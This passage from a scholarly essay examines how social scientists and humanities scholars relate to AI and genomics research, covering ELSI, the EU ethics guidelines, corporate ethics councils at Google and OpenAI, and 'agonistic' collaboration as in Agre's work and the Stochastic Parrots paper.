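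*We have never been ELSI researchers* (Myskja, Nydal and Myhr, 2014) collects the main versions of this criticism before disputing it. The anthropologists Paul Rabinow and Gaymon Bennett wrote that the genome project's funders had agreed to support ELSI on condition that it stayed downstream of the science. Langdon Winner, a political theorist, told Congress that people who study the ethics of new technology drift towards comfortable questions, and that bioethicists "rarely say 'no'". Eric Juengst, a philosopher who helped to run the ELSI programme, acknowledged that its aims ruled out research questioning the genome project itself, but added that anyone could do such research with other money.

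This is the service mode on a national scale. Dignum, Casey and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the importance of AI research beyond disciplines* that AI research has copied this division of labour, with social scientists again representing the public or criticising the design after it is made.

For its first few years ELSI had a joint working group with some independence, which set up task forces and drafted policy options on matters such as insurance. In 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. Its chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned in protest at what she saw as interference in its budget and public positions. Her temporary replacement, the sociologist Troy Duster, wanted it to be autonomous. He called a split of 95% for sequencing and 5% for its social consequences absurd, and asked, "What about 50:50?" Collins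 replied that the group needed some limits because it was not a free-standing commission. After an outside review the remaining members resigned, and by 1997 the group's advisory role had ended. Its successors mostly analysed the grants and suggested priorities.

Dolan and colleagues leave open whether Collins meant to curb the group. They note that other committees took over its policy work, although few were truly independent of the NIH. Whatever Collins intended, the director had final authority in any disagreement with the ethicists.

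Myskja and colleagues reply that the critics make sweeping claims about a whole field with almost no documentation. Several early ELSI projects attacked the assumptions and goals of the genome project, and one of the first books associated with the programme, *The Code of Codes*, included three well-known sceptics. Myskja and colleagues add that scientists stop listening to ethicists who only approve. This is doubtful, since a scientist who mainly wants to be seen consulting an ethicist may be content with approval. The examples show that people who received ELSI money still criticised the project, but not that anyone with authority over it changed it in response.

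### Whether experts reassure anyone

Watson, the best source on how the programme affected the genome project's reputation, said, "It kept us from being attacked." *Grand Challenges in Global Health*, a paper about a later ethics programme, quotes the remark. According to Andrews, Watson was harsher at a genetics policy meeting, where he said he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done", led by the former child star Shirley Temple Black. Andrews had left the programme after a quarrel, and Watson may have been joking. In a 1992 article, he and Juengst wrote that scientists should think about the project's social outcomes from the start, so he may have wanted both advice and protection.

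Watson did not say in his testimony which critics the programme had won over, and some of them may have cared more about the promised cures than about the ethics budget.

An experiment could separate these influences. Researchers could randomly assign people to three groups and show them all the same announcement of a new AI product. One group would read nothing about ethics, another would read that a board of ethicists had advised the company, and the third would read that the board could have blocked the release. Everyone would then say how much they trusted the product and whether they wanted a government inspection. The charge would gain support if the advisory board raised trust about as much as the board with a veto, because people would be giving the company credit for a power that the ethicists did not have. The experiment should include officials and journalists as well as the general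 public, since a company has more to fear from them.

The main objection to this premise is that experts can also attract suspicion. An audience may dislike the people a company has chosen, or one of the experts may become the company's most credible critic, and both have happened in AI.

### Whether reassured people ask for less

Showing that an audience asked for less requires knowing what it would otherwise have asked for, and the history of ELSI comes close to providing that evidence. In 1992 a House of Representatives committee recommended an independent commission on the social implications of the genome project, supported by part of the ELSI grant money, because the existing programmes mainly funded academic research. The law Congress passed in 1993 guaranteed the NIH programme its 5%, and a national bioethics commission did not begin work until 1996. ELSI may have delayed the commission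 by making it seem less urgent, or Congress may have been busy with other things.

Environmental policy offers experimental evidence. In 2019 the political scientists Neil Malhotra and Michael Tomz and the psychologist Benoît Monin published experiments testing how voters, activists and government officials responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. People may be less impressed by a panel that only gives advice, since a voluntary programme at least promises to cut some pollution. But the experiments make it hard to dismiss the premise as a conspiracy theory.

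Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) give an example from AI in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. The European Parliament uses Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives. Smart and colleagues say that the Parliament chose them because Anthropic claimed that its training method aligns them with human values, although nobody had independently evaluated the method. If so, an ethical label took the place of an audit. But the example concerns a label rather than a group of experts, and Smart and colleagues do not show that the Parliament would have commissioned an evaluation without the label.

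ELSI is also the best evidence against this premise, because its researchers helped bring about new law. Dolan and colleagues list the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 among the programme's policy outcomes. The act forbids US health insurers and employers to discriminate on the basis of genetic information. An ELSI task force had made recommendations on insurance in the early 1990s, and a 1996 law stopped health insurers from treating a genetic predisposition as an existing illness. ELSI findings also informed a government report that became part of the evidence in the case where the Supreme Court ruled against Myriad Genetics, a company with patents on human genes.

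The ELSI programme's share of the credit for these laws is uncertain, because Dolan works at a centre it funds and many other people campaigned for them. But even a small share would count against the charge, because it would mean that people paid by the genome project pressed for stronger rules and helped to get some passed.

The new rules bind insurers, employers and patent holders, but none of them restrained the sequencing. Geneticists had reason to welcome the ban on discrimination, since people who fear for their insurance may refuse to give a DNA sample. ELSI researchers had little power over the genome project, so the charge describes their relation to the geneticists quite well. But they had a fair amount of influence on the law around the project, so the charge is a poor description of their effect on the public.

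### Europe's missing red lines

The European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018 and asked it first for ethics guidelines, which came out in April 2019, and then for recommendations on policy and investment. According to Klöver and Fanta, 23 of the group's 52 members came from companies such as Google, Nokia and IBM, and industry made up half the group when members from lobbying associations were included. The group had four experts in ethics.

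Metzinger, who teaches at the University of Mainz, was a member. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were to define "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops they proposed a list that included research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. Industry members pressed for the term "red lines" to be removed, and both it and "non-negotiable" disappeared from the text. The final version referred to "tensions" between principles that developers should weigh up and document. In slides for the European Parliament a few weeks before publication, Metzinger (2019) said that industry had strongly dominated the guidelines and that their concrete recommendations lacked real substance.

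The ethicists thus had some say in the question but could not keep their answer from being changed. Pressure came from ethicists as well as industry. Metzinger and others had also drafted a section on long-term risks, such as systems that become intelligent enough to act independently, but it was reduced to a footnote. Klöver and Fanta report that two other members who worked on ethics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, had threatened to withdraw if these concerns stayed in.

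This episode doesn't fit the charge well. Dignum and Floridi had no veto, but their threat to leave gave them influence, because an ethics panel whose best-known ethicists walk out is worse than no panel. Experts who lend legitimacy can also threaten to withdraw it. Dignum and Floridi used that threat against another ethicist, and the warning they removed concerned a risk that many AI safety researchers now consider central.

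Metzinger's verdict was also more mixed than the phrase "ethics washing" suggests. In an opinion piece excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject. His larger complaint was about delay. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) reports his view that technology companies were funding ethics research to create an illusion of action. The expert group did delay its discussion of legislation. Klöver and Fanta write that it broke off the discussion in November 2018, for fear of not finishing the ethics guidelines on time, and had not resumed it when the guidelines appeared.

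But the guidelines did not satisfy everyone who wanted law. Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a seat in the group, responded by urging the Commission to set red lines. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, treated the guidelines as a stage towards a proper framework for governing AI. The Commission's next step was a policy paper in February 2020. It disappointed Metzinger and Coeckelbergh, who asked in *Und was ist mit der Ethik?* whether the group's ethicists had been only a fig leaf.

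Four years later the European Union adopted its AI Act. The act bans social scoring and, with exceptions, police use of live facial recognition in public places. It also requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. It does not cover military uses. The act therefore restores three of the four red lines mentioned above in some form, and backs them with fines. The guidelines may have delayed legislation by a year, or European laws of this size may always take that long. Either way, the audience eventually demanded more than the experts' document contained, so the charge looks weaker now than it did in 2019.

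### Google's council and its two team leaders

In late March 2019 Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on the ethics of AI. The members included Floridi and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was to meet four times that year and had no power to stop the company from doing anything. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James because of her views on transgender people and immigrants, and one member withdrew. Google cancelled the council about a week after announcing it, before it had met.

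Google could abolish its council within a week, so the council had no power over the company. But contrary to the charge, the council didn't give Google legitimacy. It reassured nobody and brought Google more criticism than the company would have faced without it. Google's own employees forced the company to change course by objecting to the council's membership.

The departures that followed show more about power. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 they and colleagues wrote a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, on the dangers of large language models, including their energy use, the prejudices in their training data, and the ease with which readers mistake fluent text for understanding. Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names, saying the paper ignored relevant research. Gebru set conditions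 for agreeing and said she would otherwise arrange to leave. In December 2020 Google told her that it accepted her resignation, but she said she had been fired. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files out of its systems. She had reportedly been searching her correspondence for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. The paper appeared in March 2021.

Gebru and Mitchell, both computer scientists, could not get their employer to tolerate a critical paper. Their case supports the claim that internal critics lack power, but not the claim that engineers have power and scholars from other fields do not.

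A recent dispute at OpenAI suggests the same. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote to the company's oversight bodies in October 2026, a week after OpenAI dismissed them. All three had worked on safety and alignment, and one had helped write the company's safety strategy. They said that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. This is one side's account, but if technical staff with such responsibilities feel so exposed, a sociologist's weak position may have more to do with employment than with sociology. To show that the social sciences and humanities in particular lend legitimacy without power, a critic would have to compare how the same company treats a philosopher and an engineer who raise the same objection.

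Public departures also reduce any legitimacy the experts had lent the company. Once Gebru and Mitchell were gone, Google could no longer cite them as proof that it welcomed criticism.

### OpenAI's advisers and the erotic chatbot

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI introduced a council of psychologists, psychiatrists and other specialists to advise it on users' mental health. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says the council will also pose questions and help define healthy interaction with AI. Of its own role, the company says, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." OpenAI had already consulted some of the members informally. It says they helped it choose which parental controls to build first, and that their feedback shaped the tone of the messages it sends to parents when a teenager appears to be in distress.

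Within hours of introducing the council, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, surprised the company's own staff by announcing that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to verified adults. In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on the plan. It had already told the members that it meant to go ahead, but they objected unanimously, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a report in the *Wall Street Journal*. They expected users to become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and minors to get round the age check. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned against creating a "sexy suicide coach".

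In March 2026, however, OpenAI put the plan on hold indefinitely, which makes the case a weaker example of the charge. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists several reasons besides the council's objections. Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. The system for estimating users' ages was wrong about one time in ten. At least eight lawsuits accused ChatGPT of contributing to deaths, and some investors saw little profit in the feature and a large risk to the company's reputation. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) adds that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating how chatbots from several companies affected children and teenagers.

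Any two or three of these might have been enough without the council. But OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, which is close to the council's concern. The advisers may have supplied the argument that persuaded staff and investors, or the company may have had several reasons to retreat and given the most respectable one. Outsiders can't tell which, because they know of the council's objection only through the press.

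Whether the council is ethics washing also depends on the decision, because the same advisers can influence small matters without having any real say in large ones. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the experts shaped the messages to parents. They seem to have had no influence on the October announcement, and their part in the later halt is unknown.

### Ethics washing and ethics bashing

Wagner's *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* is one of the best-known versions of the charge. Wagner argues that companies and governments can use ethics as a soft alternative to binding rules, and can go "ethics shopping", choosing from many sets of principles the ones that constrain them least. He did not reject ethical commitments, but wanted them to come with outside participation, independent oversight and a clear statement of what happens when they conflict with the law.

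Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, identifies three weaknesses in the ethics that technology companies practise. It is vague and unenforced, it focuses on individual engineers and their designs, and companies absorb it into their commercial aims. For example, ethics staff learned to present fairness to product teams as quality. These weaknesses allow a company to use the language of ethics to disarm critics and resist regulation. Green responds by treating ethics as something people fight over, and by asking who gets to define it and what effects it has in practice.

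Some critics went further and began to treat "ethics" itself as a kind of public relations. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, argues that this is also a mistake. She describes three misunderstandings behind it: that moral philosophy is a communications strategy, that it is a rival to political organising and representation, and that it is ivory-tower theorising about problems that need practical solutions. For Bietti, moral philosophy is a form of inquiry that helps people compare policies, including letting companies regulate themselves. Such an inquiry might examine ethics boards as one possible arrangement, and might reject them.

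Bietti is right that a company's misuse of ethicists does not logically count against ethics itself. The charge of ethics washing is a moral claim, since it assumes that somebody deserved a say and didn't get one. A critic who gives up on ethics can no longer explain why that was wrong.

Her reply is a much weaker defence of the boards. A philosopher may do excellent work on an advisory council whose advice nobody follows, and that work may even make the council more reassuring. Mussgnug has a similar worry that borrowed norms can make applied AI look more respectable than it is. One can defend moral philosophy and still criticise the positions companies give philosophers, so Bietti and Green disagree less than the two slogans suggest.

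Harcourt (2026) argues in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* that criticism of AI can easily obscure people's own responsibility for the values and behaviour that AI systems embody. His argument is relevant when a critic blames a company alone for a product that millions of people wanted, but it doesn't excuse a company that ignored its advisers.

### What would refute the charge

The clearest refutation in a given case would be a documented halt. The records would have to show what the organisation planned, what the experts advised, and that the organisation then gave up something it wanted. They would also have to make other explanations for the halt unlikely. OpenAI's retreat does not meet this last condition, but it would if minutes showed that the investors changed their minds after reading the council's objections.

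A change short of a halt can also refute the charge, but how convincingly depends on what it costs the company. Kinder wording in a message to parents is an improvement, but a company might well have chosen it without a council. Delaying a profitable feature by six months to meet the experts' objections would be much better evidence of their power.

Experts with a formal veto may have power even if they never use it, because teams may drop their worst ideas before the review. To test this, researchers would have to compare what teams proposed before and after the review board existed.

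The charge can also fail because of how the audience responds. If a legislator reads the experts' report and writes a stricter law, the experts have not reduced the demand for law, even if the project they advised went ahead unchanged. Part of the charge against ELSI fails for this reason. The charge also fails if the audience was never impressed, as with Google's council.

Critics need to say in advance what evidence would count against the charge. If they treat an ethicist's silence as proof that the company has captured her, and her criticism as proof that it keeps her for show, then no evidence could. Myskja and colleagues made a similar complaint about Winner's claim that ELSI research was timid. They argued that the claim was trivially true if it meant some of the research, and undocumented if it meant most of it. A critic could avoid this problem by naming one decision, one audience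 and the stronger measure that the audience would have demanded if the expert had not been involved.

Confirming the charge also takes evidence, and the strongest would be a case in which a company rejected its experts' advice and later cited the consultation to a regulator or the public. Experts who fear being used this way can try to protect themselves before they join. Dignum and Floridi could threaten to walk out because everyone would have learned why, but an adviser whose contract keeps the reasons for a resignation secret cannot make the same threat.

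## The agonistic mode: joint work that contests the disciplines

In the agonistic mode, scholars work with engineers to change something that engineering, their own discipline, or both take for granted. Scholars may want to work this way even if they don't want to answer engineers' questions or make engineers' decisions look respectable.

### What makes joint work agonistic

Barry and Born define the agonistic mode by what its participants want, so a project can be agonistic and still fail. This definition also makes the label easy to claim, since anyone can announce a wish to challenge assumptions. The label is harder to misuse if we ask which assumption the participants want to change and what they are making together while they try, such as a program, an experiment or a jointly written paper.

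Critics can also contest a discipline from outside, without any joint work. In 2020 a program that sharpened blurred photographs turned a picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, wrote on Twitter that machine-learning systems are biased when their data is biased. Hundreds of people joined the argument over the next few days. Some defended his statement as a correct technical explanation, while others accused him of ignoring scholars who had long argued that the problem went beyond data. Zajko (2020) observes in *Conservative AI and social inequality* that people were using "bias" in very different senses.

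Zajko, a sociologist, would rather talk about inequality than bias. A developer who thinks a crime-prediction system has biased data will look for better data. One who thinks in terms of inequality also has to ask whether a more accurate tool for the police makes people safer when the police are a source of danger. Getting AI researchers to think this way is an agonistic aim, but Zajko was addressing another field from outside it, and nobody had to build anything with the concept.

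Refusal goes further than criticism. In slides for a humanities audience, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (Bender, 2025), the linguist Emily Bender urges scholars to resist calls to use AI in their teaching and research. Refusal can be the right choice, and it prevents a company from citing a scholar's cooperation, but it ends joint work.

Ordinary disagreement is harder to tell apart from contest, because both happen inside a team. If a psychologist and an engineer disagree about whether fifty raters are enough to judge a chatbot's helpfulness, they can settle it with a calculation that both accept. But if the psychologist doubts that raters' approval measures helpfulness at all, adding raters won't settle the matter, because the two disagree about what would count as evidence. The work becomes agonistic when they make that doubt part of what they are studying, rather than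 noting it and carrying on with the original measure.

### An AI researcher against planning

Philip Agre earned a doctorate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1988 and spent several years trying to reform AI from inside. He called his goal a "critical technical practice". Mateas (2003), in *Reflective HCI Workshop*, describes this as technical work that questions its own philosophical and cultural foundations and uses that questioning to open up new technical possibilities.

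In an autobiographical chapter, Agre (1997) explains why AI's idea of planning was hard to challenge. AI researchers of the time commonly explained purposeful behaviour as the execution of a plan. Inside a program, a plan was a specific data structure, rather like a small program. But when researchers talked about people, they called almost any orderly behaviour the result of planning. So someone who denied that people live by plans in the narrow sense seemed to be denying that human behaviour has any order.

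Agre began by writing down episodes from his own life in great detail, such as how cutlery kept slipping into the waste disposal while he washed the dishes. He came to think that people get through the day mostly by routine dealings with familiar surroundings, and much less by solving problems in their heads. He turned to the philosopher Martin Heidegger and the sociologist Harold Garfinkel for words to describe this. At first he couldn't understand them, because he read every text as the specification of a machine. His book *Computation and Human Experience* (1997) proposes moving AI from the study of cognition to the study of activity, with different metaphors, methods, prototypes and standards of evaluation.

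Agre's colleagues replied that if his alternative was so good, he should write programs that worked better than theirs. He thought this demand sounded practical but made dissent almost impossible. Whatever he built, someone could describe it in the old vocabulary as a program that had knowledge and carried out plans, and conclude that it was nothing new.

He and a fellow student, David Chapman, built programs anyway. Agre's RA moved simulated blocks by reasoning afresh about its situation at each moment, without first making a complete plan. Chapman's Pengi worked similarly, playing a video game as a cartoon penguin. Agre later saw that both programs had kept part of what he was attacking, because they viewed their worlds from above, as if from infinitely far away. Pengi had no body and so no real location. Anything on the screen might matter at any time, and the program had constant trouble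 keeping track. Agre gave up the idea of a clean break. He now thought that technical failures were useful because they could expose confusions deep in a field's assumptions.

This case is hard to classify because little of the work was joint. Agre had sought out two critics of AI, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, but he built his programs with another AI student and drew on Heidegger and Garfinkel only through their books. Still, the modes describe relations between disciplines, and one person can bring two disciplines into conflict. The case counts as agonistic by that standard, though the challenge was mostly to AI. Agre's account describes no change in phenomenology, Heidegger's branch of philosophy, as a result of Pengi.

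Agre's experience also bears on a common objection to the agonistic mode, that engineers stop listening when they feel attacked. He agreed that they do. He thought most AI researchers, unlike social scientists, were not used to the idea that language and habit shape what people do without their noticing, so a description that a sociologist considered neutral could sound to them like an accusation of bad faith. He admitted that he had caused ill will by pressing Heidegger on people who didn't want to hear about him, and came to regard appeals to an outside authority as destructive.

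Agre recommended instead that critics work out what trouble a mistaken assumption should cause in a system built on it, and then look for that trouble in the technical work. If they find it, the engineers have a reason of their own to reconsider. This is good advice, since engineers respect a failure more than a quotation. But when the predicted trouble doesn't appear, Agre suggests asking what has hidden it, and doesn't mention that the critic may be wrong. Critics who use his method should say beforehand how much unsuccessful searching would count against their criticism.

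Agre's influence on AI is hard to judge. Other researchers were exploring similar ideas, and by 1997 their style of work was an established approach within the field. The paper on Pengi was widely cited, but Agre attributed this partly to the US military, which had become interested in autonomous battlefield robots at about the same time. He couldn't tell whether his dissent had influenced the field or had happened to suit its main sponsor. He left AI for social science. Researchers in human-computer interaction kept using his phrase, including in the title of a 2004 workshop. *Making AI Philosophical Again* (Masis, 2025) returns to his view of AI as a kind of philosophy in mathematical form.

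### Parrots and provocations

The 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which led to Timnit Gebru's departure from Google, was joint work in the ordinary sense, because a linguist wrote it with computer scientists. Much of it is criticism that engineers could make from within their own field, such as the advice to collect no more data than one can document.

In the agonistic part of their paper, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors dispute other researchers' assumption that higher scores on tests of language understanding show progress towards understanding. They argue that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", which only strings together forms of words according to how they occur in its training data. On their view, meaning requires someone who intends to communicate, so a model can score higher without getting any closer to understanding.

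They used an assumption from linguistics to contest one from computer science, but did not question the linguistic assumption itself. Models have since become far more capable, which counts against the paper's suggestion that the pursuit of larger models might be misdirecting research on language understanding. A defender can answer that ability isn't understanding, but that answer depends on the idea of meaning that is in dispute.

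Literary scholars have reasons to question that idea too. Klein, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, agree that it is essential for people conversing with a model to remember that its output has no intention behind it. But they point to other theories of meaning, such as Roland Barthes's, which holds that a text's meaning depends on the reader's interpretation and not on the author's intention. On that theory, people can find real meaning in a text that nobody meant. A linguist and a literary scholar studying chatbots together would have to argue this out even before engineers joined them.

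In the *Provocations*, Klein and colleagues make eight claims, including that generative AI can never be representative, that bigger models are not always better, and that open models and data are not an easy fix. Each claim comes with a suggested next step for AI researchers. Johnson (2026), in a post also called *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, explains that she and her co-authors added action steps when they revised the essay.

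The claim about representation is the clearest attempt to change an assumption. Engineers usually treat a gap in a dataset as a fault and try to fill it or correct for it. Historians of slavery work with archives that left many people's lives unrecorded, and nobody can now recover them. Johnson, one of these historians, borrowed the database term "null value", which marks an empty field, to hold a place for such people. Klein and colleagues want AI researchers to stop searching for a representative dataset and instead describe the perspective that each dataset contains. They also warn against filling gaps with invented material.

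Accepting this would change a developer's work. Suppose a company trains a model on nineteenth-century newspapers that seldom quote enslaved people. An engineer might generate artificial testimony to balance the data. Klein and colleagues would have the company record that the testimony is missing, and perhaps have the model's answers mention the gap. Other harms of unbalanced data are easier to repair. If a speech recogniser fails on Scottish accents, the company can record more Scottish speakers and serve its customers better, even though the dataset still won't represent everyone.

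Most of the suggested steps require less of AI researchers. Researchers would read more theories of language, say which definition of culture they are using, and ask whether a small model would do the job, involving "domain experts" if so. An expert who joins after the engineers have chosen the task may end up in the service mode. The humanities also have little to give up. Klein and colleagues describe their provocations as "bridges and not walls" and want AI research to take in what the humanities already know.

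The essay is therefore closer to outside criticism with an invitation to collaborate. Some of the projects it mentions come nearer to joint work. For instance, Ted Underwood and collaborators are training a language model only on nineteenth-century English writing to run counterfactual experiments on the past. This could unsettle literary history as well as computing, because historians would have to decide what they can learn about the dead from an experiment on a model.

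Klein and colleagues also contest the standing of philosophy, the only humanities discipline prominent at FAccT, the main conference on fairness in computing. By one count, philosophy accounted for 11% of the papers there. They suspect that technical researchers like analytic philosophy because it generalises and isolates variables much as engineers do. If so, a project can recruit a philosopher who does little to challenge its assumptions.

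### The argument for contest in AI research

Dignum and colleagues make the most explicit case for the agonistic mode in AI, in the 2024 paper that criticised the downstream role of social scientists. The seven authors work in computing, law, political science, business, medicine and media technology. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most interdisciplinary work builds bridges between disciplines, and the disciplines at either end stay as they were.
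2. A dominant discipline can act as gatekeeper, deciding who crosses the bridge and in which direction.
3. AI presents the humanities and social sciences with something their concepts do not fit, because they have mostly treated intelligence as a human property.
4. Both sides therefore need to change, and research should explore the space between the disciplines instead of connecting them.

The first two premises fit many projects, but they do not show that bridges must work this way. In METHAD, the Munich group's system for advising hospitals on moral dilemmas, the engineers and the ethicist both had to adapt their ideas, and nobody set out to contest a discipline. A gatekeeper can also control an agonistic project, since whoever holds the grant can end it.

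The third premise is the most original, because it applies the demand for change to the scholars who usually make it. Dignum and colleagues say that people cannot study AI systems as if they were human, because these systems are engineered products that carry the values of whoever commissioned and designed them. For example, a psychologist might give a chatbot a personality questionnaire. When a person gives similar answers to related questions, psychologists infer a lasting trait. But a chatbot might give similar answers because the questionnaire was in its training data, and different ones if someone reorders the options. The psychologist therefore can't just apply the idea of a trait to the chatbot, and has to ask what that idea was supposed to explain.

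Dignum and colleagues exaggerate how settled the old view was. Philosophers have argued about machine minds since at least 1950, and psychologists have long studied intelligence in animals. But Dignum and colleagues are right that familiar methods can mislead when the subject is a machine. A psychologist and an engineer could investigate that problem together without either serving the other.

One of their examples shows how contest can improve a question. Engineers can use AI to time a city's traffic lights so that cars move faster, perhaps without anyone asking whether the city could have fewer cars on the road at rush hour. A transport sociologist who joined the project to survey drivers about the new timings would be in the service mode, while one who got the team to compare better lights with fewer cars would have changed what the project was about.

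Dignum and colleagues call for an agonistic relation to existing disciplines, but they justify it by appealing to "ideas of unified science, general knowledge, synthesis and integration of knowledge", a phrase they take from Klein. Those are reasons for the integrative mode, since someone who wants knowledge to form a single whole will regard conflict between disciplines as a stage to get through. Someone in the agonistic mode may think that sociology and computer science should go on disagreeing about what an AI system is.

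The guidelines also put collaboration, in place of competition, at the heart of good research. This is compatible with an agonistic approach, because the competition they reject is for jobs and prizes, and people can stop competing for those while arguing hard about ideas. A more telling sign of tension is how little conflict the guidelines contain. In the 2023 version, Dignum and colleagues advised researchers to treat tensions between disciplines as a resource, though they did not use the word "agonistic". The 2024 version uses the word but no longer includes that guideline.

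A defender could reconcile the two aims by saying that contest comes first and synthesis later. Dignum and colleagues note that several established disciplines began as interdisciplinary ventures or were remade by them. But the defender would then need to explain how researchers can tell when to move from contest to synthesis, and who decides.

### Judging the results

Reviewers still need a way to judge work that disputes their own discipline's standards. Dignum and colleagues propose judging it by how well it engages the people affected and contributes to change, and giving less weight to citations. They also propose that reviewers ask AI researchers to justify using only one discipline.

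Both proposals have risks. The public can welcome a bad idea or reject one that turns out to be right. An engineer who has to explain why other disciplines are absent may add a sociologist's name to the application and carry on as before, which would produce more of the token service that Dignum and colleagues dislike.

A better standard would be whether the new assumption lets researchers find or do something that the old one made difficult. Da Costa's pigeons meet this standard if moving sensors reveal dirty air that the fixed stations missed. Agre's work meets it in part, since RA and Pengi could improvise in ways that a program committed to a finished plan could not. Engineers and social scientists can both check such results, even if they still disagree about why they matter. The standard is harder to apply to a purely conceptual gain, such as a better account of meaning. Some projects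 will also need new measures, such as the commonality metric that media scholars and computer scientists had to devise for recommender systems.

### Making conflict part of the work

Social scientists who worked with synthetic biologists have given the most practical advice on how to disagree with collaborators and keep working together. Balmer, Calvert and colleagues (2016) draw on more than 48 researcher-years of such work, by their count, in *Five rules of thumb for post-ELSI interdisciplinary collaborations*. They use "post-ELSI" to mean collaboration in which social scientists do more than comment on the consequences of somebody else's science. The group's earlier paper, *Taking roles in interdisciplinary collaborations* (2015), describes roles they had chosen and others that colleagues had "foisted upon" them.

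Their five rules are these:

- **Experiment together.** Scientists must be willing to change their daily work too, and should commit themselves to this before the grant application succeeds. Social scientists should usually refuse last-minute invitations.
- **Take risks.** This includes trying new ways to present research, such as art and design, when scientists find academic social science unreadable.
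- **Reflect together on the collaboration.** Partners discuss how each of them experiences it, who is vulnerable, and whose contributions count.
- **Talk openly about goals you don't share.** The partners may not end up with the same goals, but they will understand each other better.
- **Be neighbourly.** Partners respect their differences, and treat conflicts and the causes of those conflicts as part of the collaboration.

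Balmer and colleagues do not use the word "agonistic", and their rules would also help a team in the integrative mode. But the rule about openness removes an obstacle to contest, because people who hide their goals are unlikely to discuss their assumptions about what a cell or an AI system is. A team can still dispute its goals without disputing those assumptions.

It is also the most debatable rule. Balmer and colleagues cite a rival view, from Des Fitzgerald and others, that collaborators in some settings do better to partly conceal their aims. They reply that concealment becomes unbearable in a long collaboration, and that openness is usually worth the risk even when it ends the relationship. This advice is easier to follow for a professor than for a sociologist on a two-year contract, who may have to look for another job if she tells the principal investigator that she doubts the value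 of the whole project.

Balmer and colleagues acknowledge that the professional risks are greatest for researchers, especially junior ones, whose jobs depend on grants led by natural scientists, and that universities tend to value interdisciplinary publications less. Dignum and colleagues add that such publications are scattered over many journals, which lowers the citation scores that hiring committees look at. They also say that the real results may take five to ten years to appear, and a postdoctoral researcher could go through three or four contracts in that time. Both groups want institutions to protect people who take these risks. Until institutions do, it would be fairer for tenured scholars to do most of the contesting.

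Felicity Callard and Des Fitzgerald, who had both collaborated with neuroscientists, warned in *Rethinking Interdisciplinarity across the Social Sciences and Neurosciences* (2015) that the ideal of an equal and reciprocal partnership can hide the power some partners have over others. If everyone on a project agrees that they are equals, it is awkward to mention that one of them controls the laboratory, the budget and the order of names on the paper, and a junior partner who does mention it may seem to be spoiling the partnership.

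The warning applies to Dignum and colleagues, who call for a dialogue without hierarchy but do not say how to remove the hierarchy. It applies less to Balmer and colleagues, who want partners to discuss power openly. They complain that scientists expect social scientists to write plainly but publish papers that outsiders cannot understand. They also say that social scientists have to empathise with those in power, who seldom have to empathise with them. Discussing these inequalities does not remove them, and Balmer and colleagues concede that universities, funders and governments create obstacles that partners cannot overcome by treating each other well. They advise social scientists to leave collaborations that aren't working.

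### How much friction

The sociologist of science Helga Nowotny, a former president of the European Research Council, thinks AI may tempt people to avoid such difficulties. *Bringing back friction* (Nowotny, 2025) contrasts two kinds of interdisciplinary work. In the first, AI lets people combine knowledge from many fields quickly, and specialists no longer have to learn one another's languages. The second, which she calls humanistic, is slow and quarrelsome. It forces people to reconsider what they want to achieve together, and she believes creativity depends on it.

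Nowotny's main example of the fast kind is AlphaFold2, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A team from statistics, structural biology, chemistry and software engineering built it, using data that thousands of scientists had put in a public database. It has predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins, when a single one might once have taken a doctoral student a whole thesis. Nowotny doesn't dispute this success, but she worries that people will expect work on politics or welfare to go as smoothly, when those affected may not even agree that there is a problem.

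She also describes language models that each play a specialist from one discipline and hold "team meetings", guided by a human scientist, to decide the next step in their research. Such meetings quickly combine what the disciplines already know. But the human scientist sets the goal in advance, so nobody is there to reject it.

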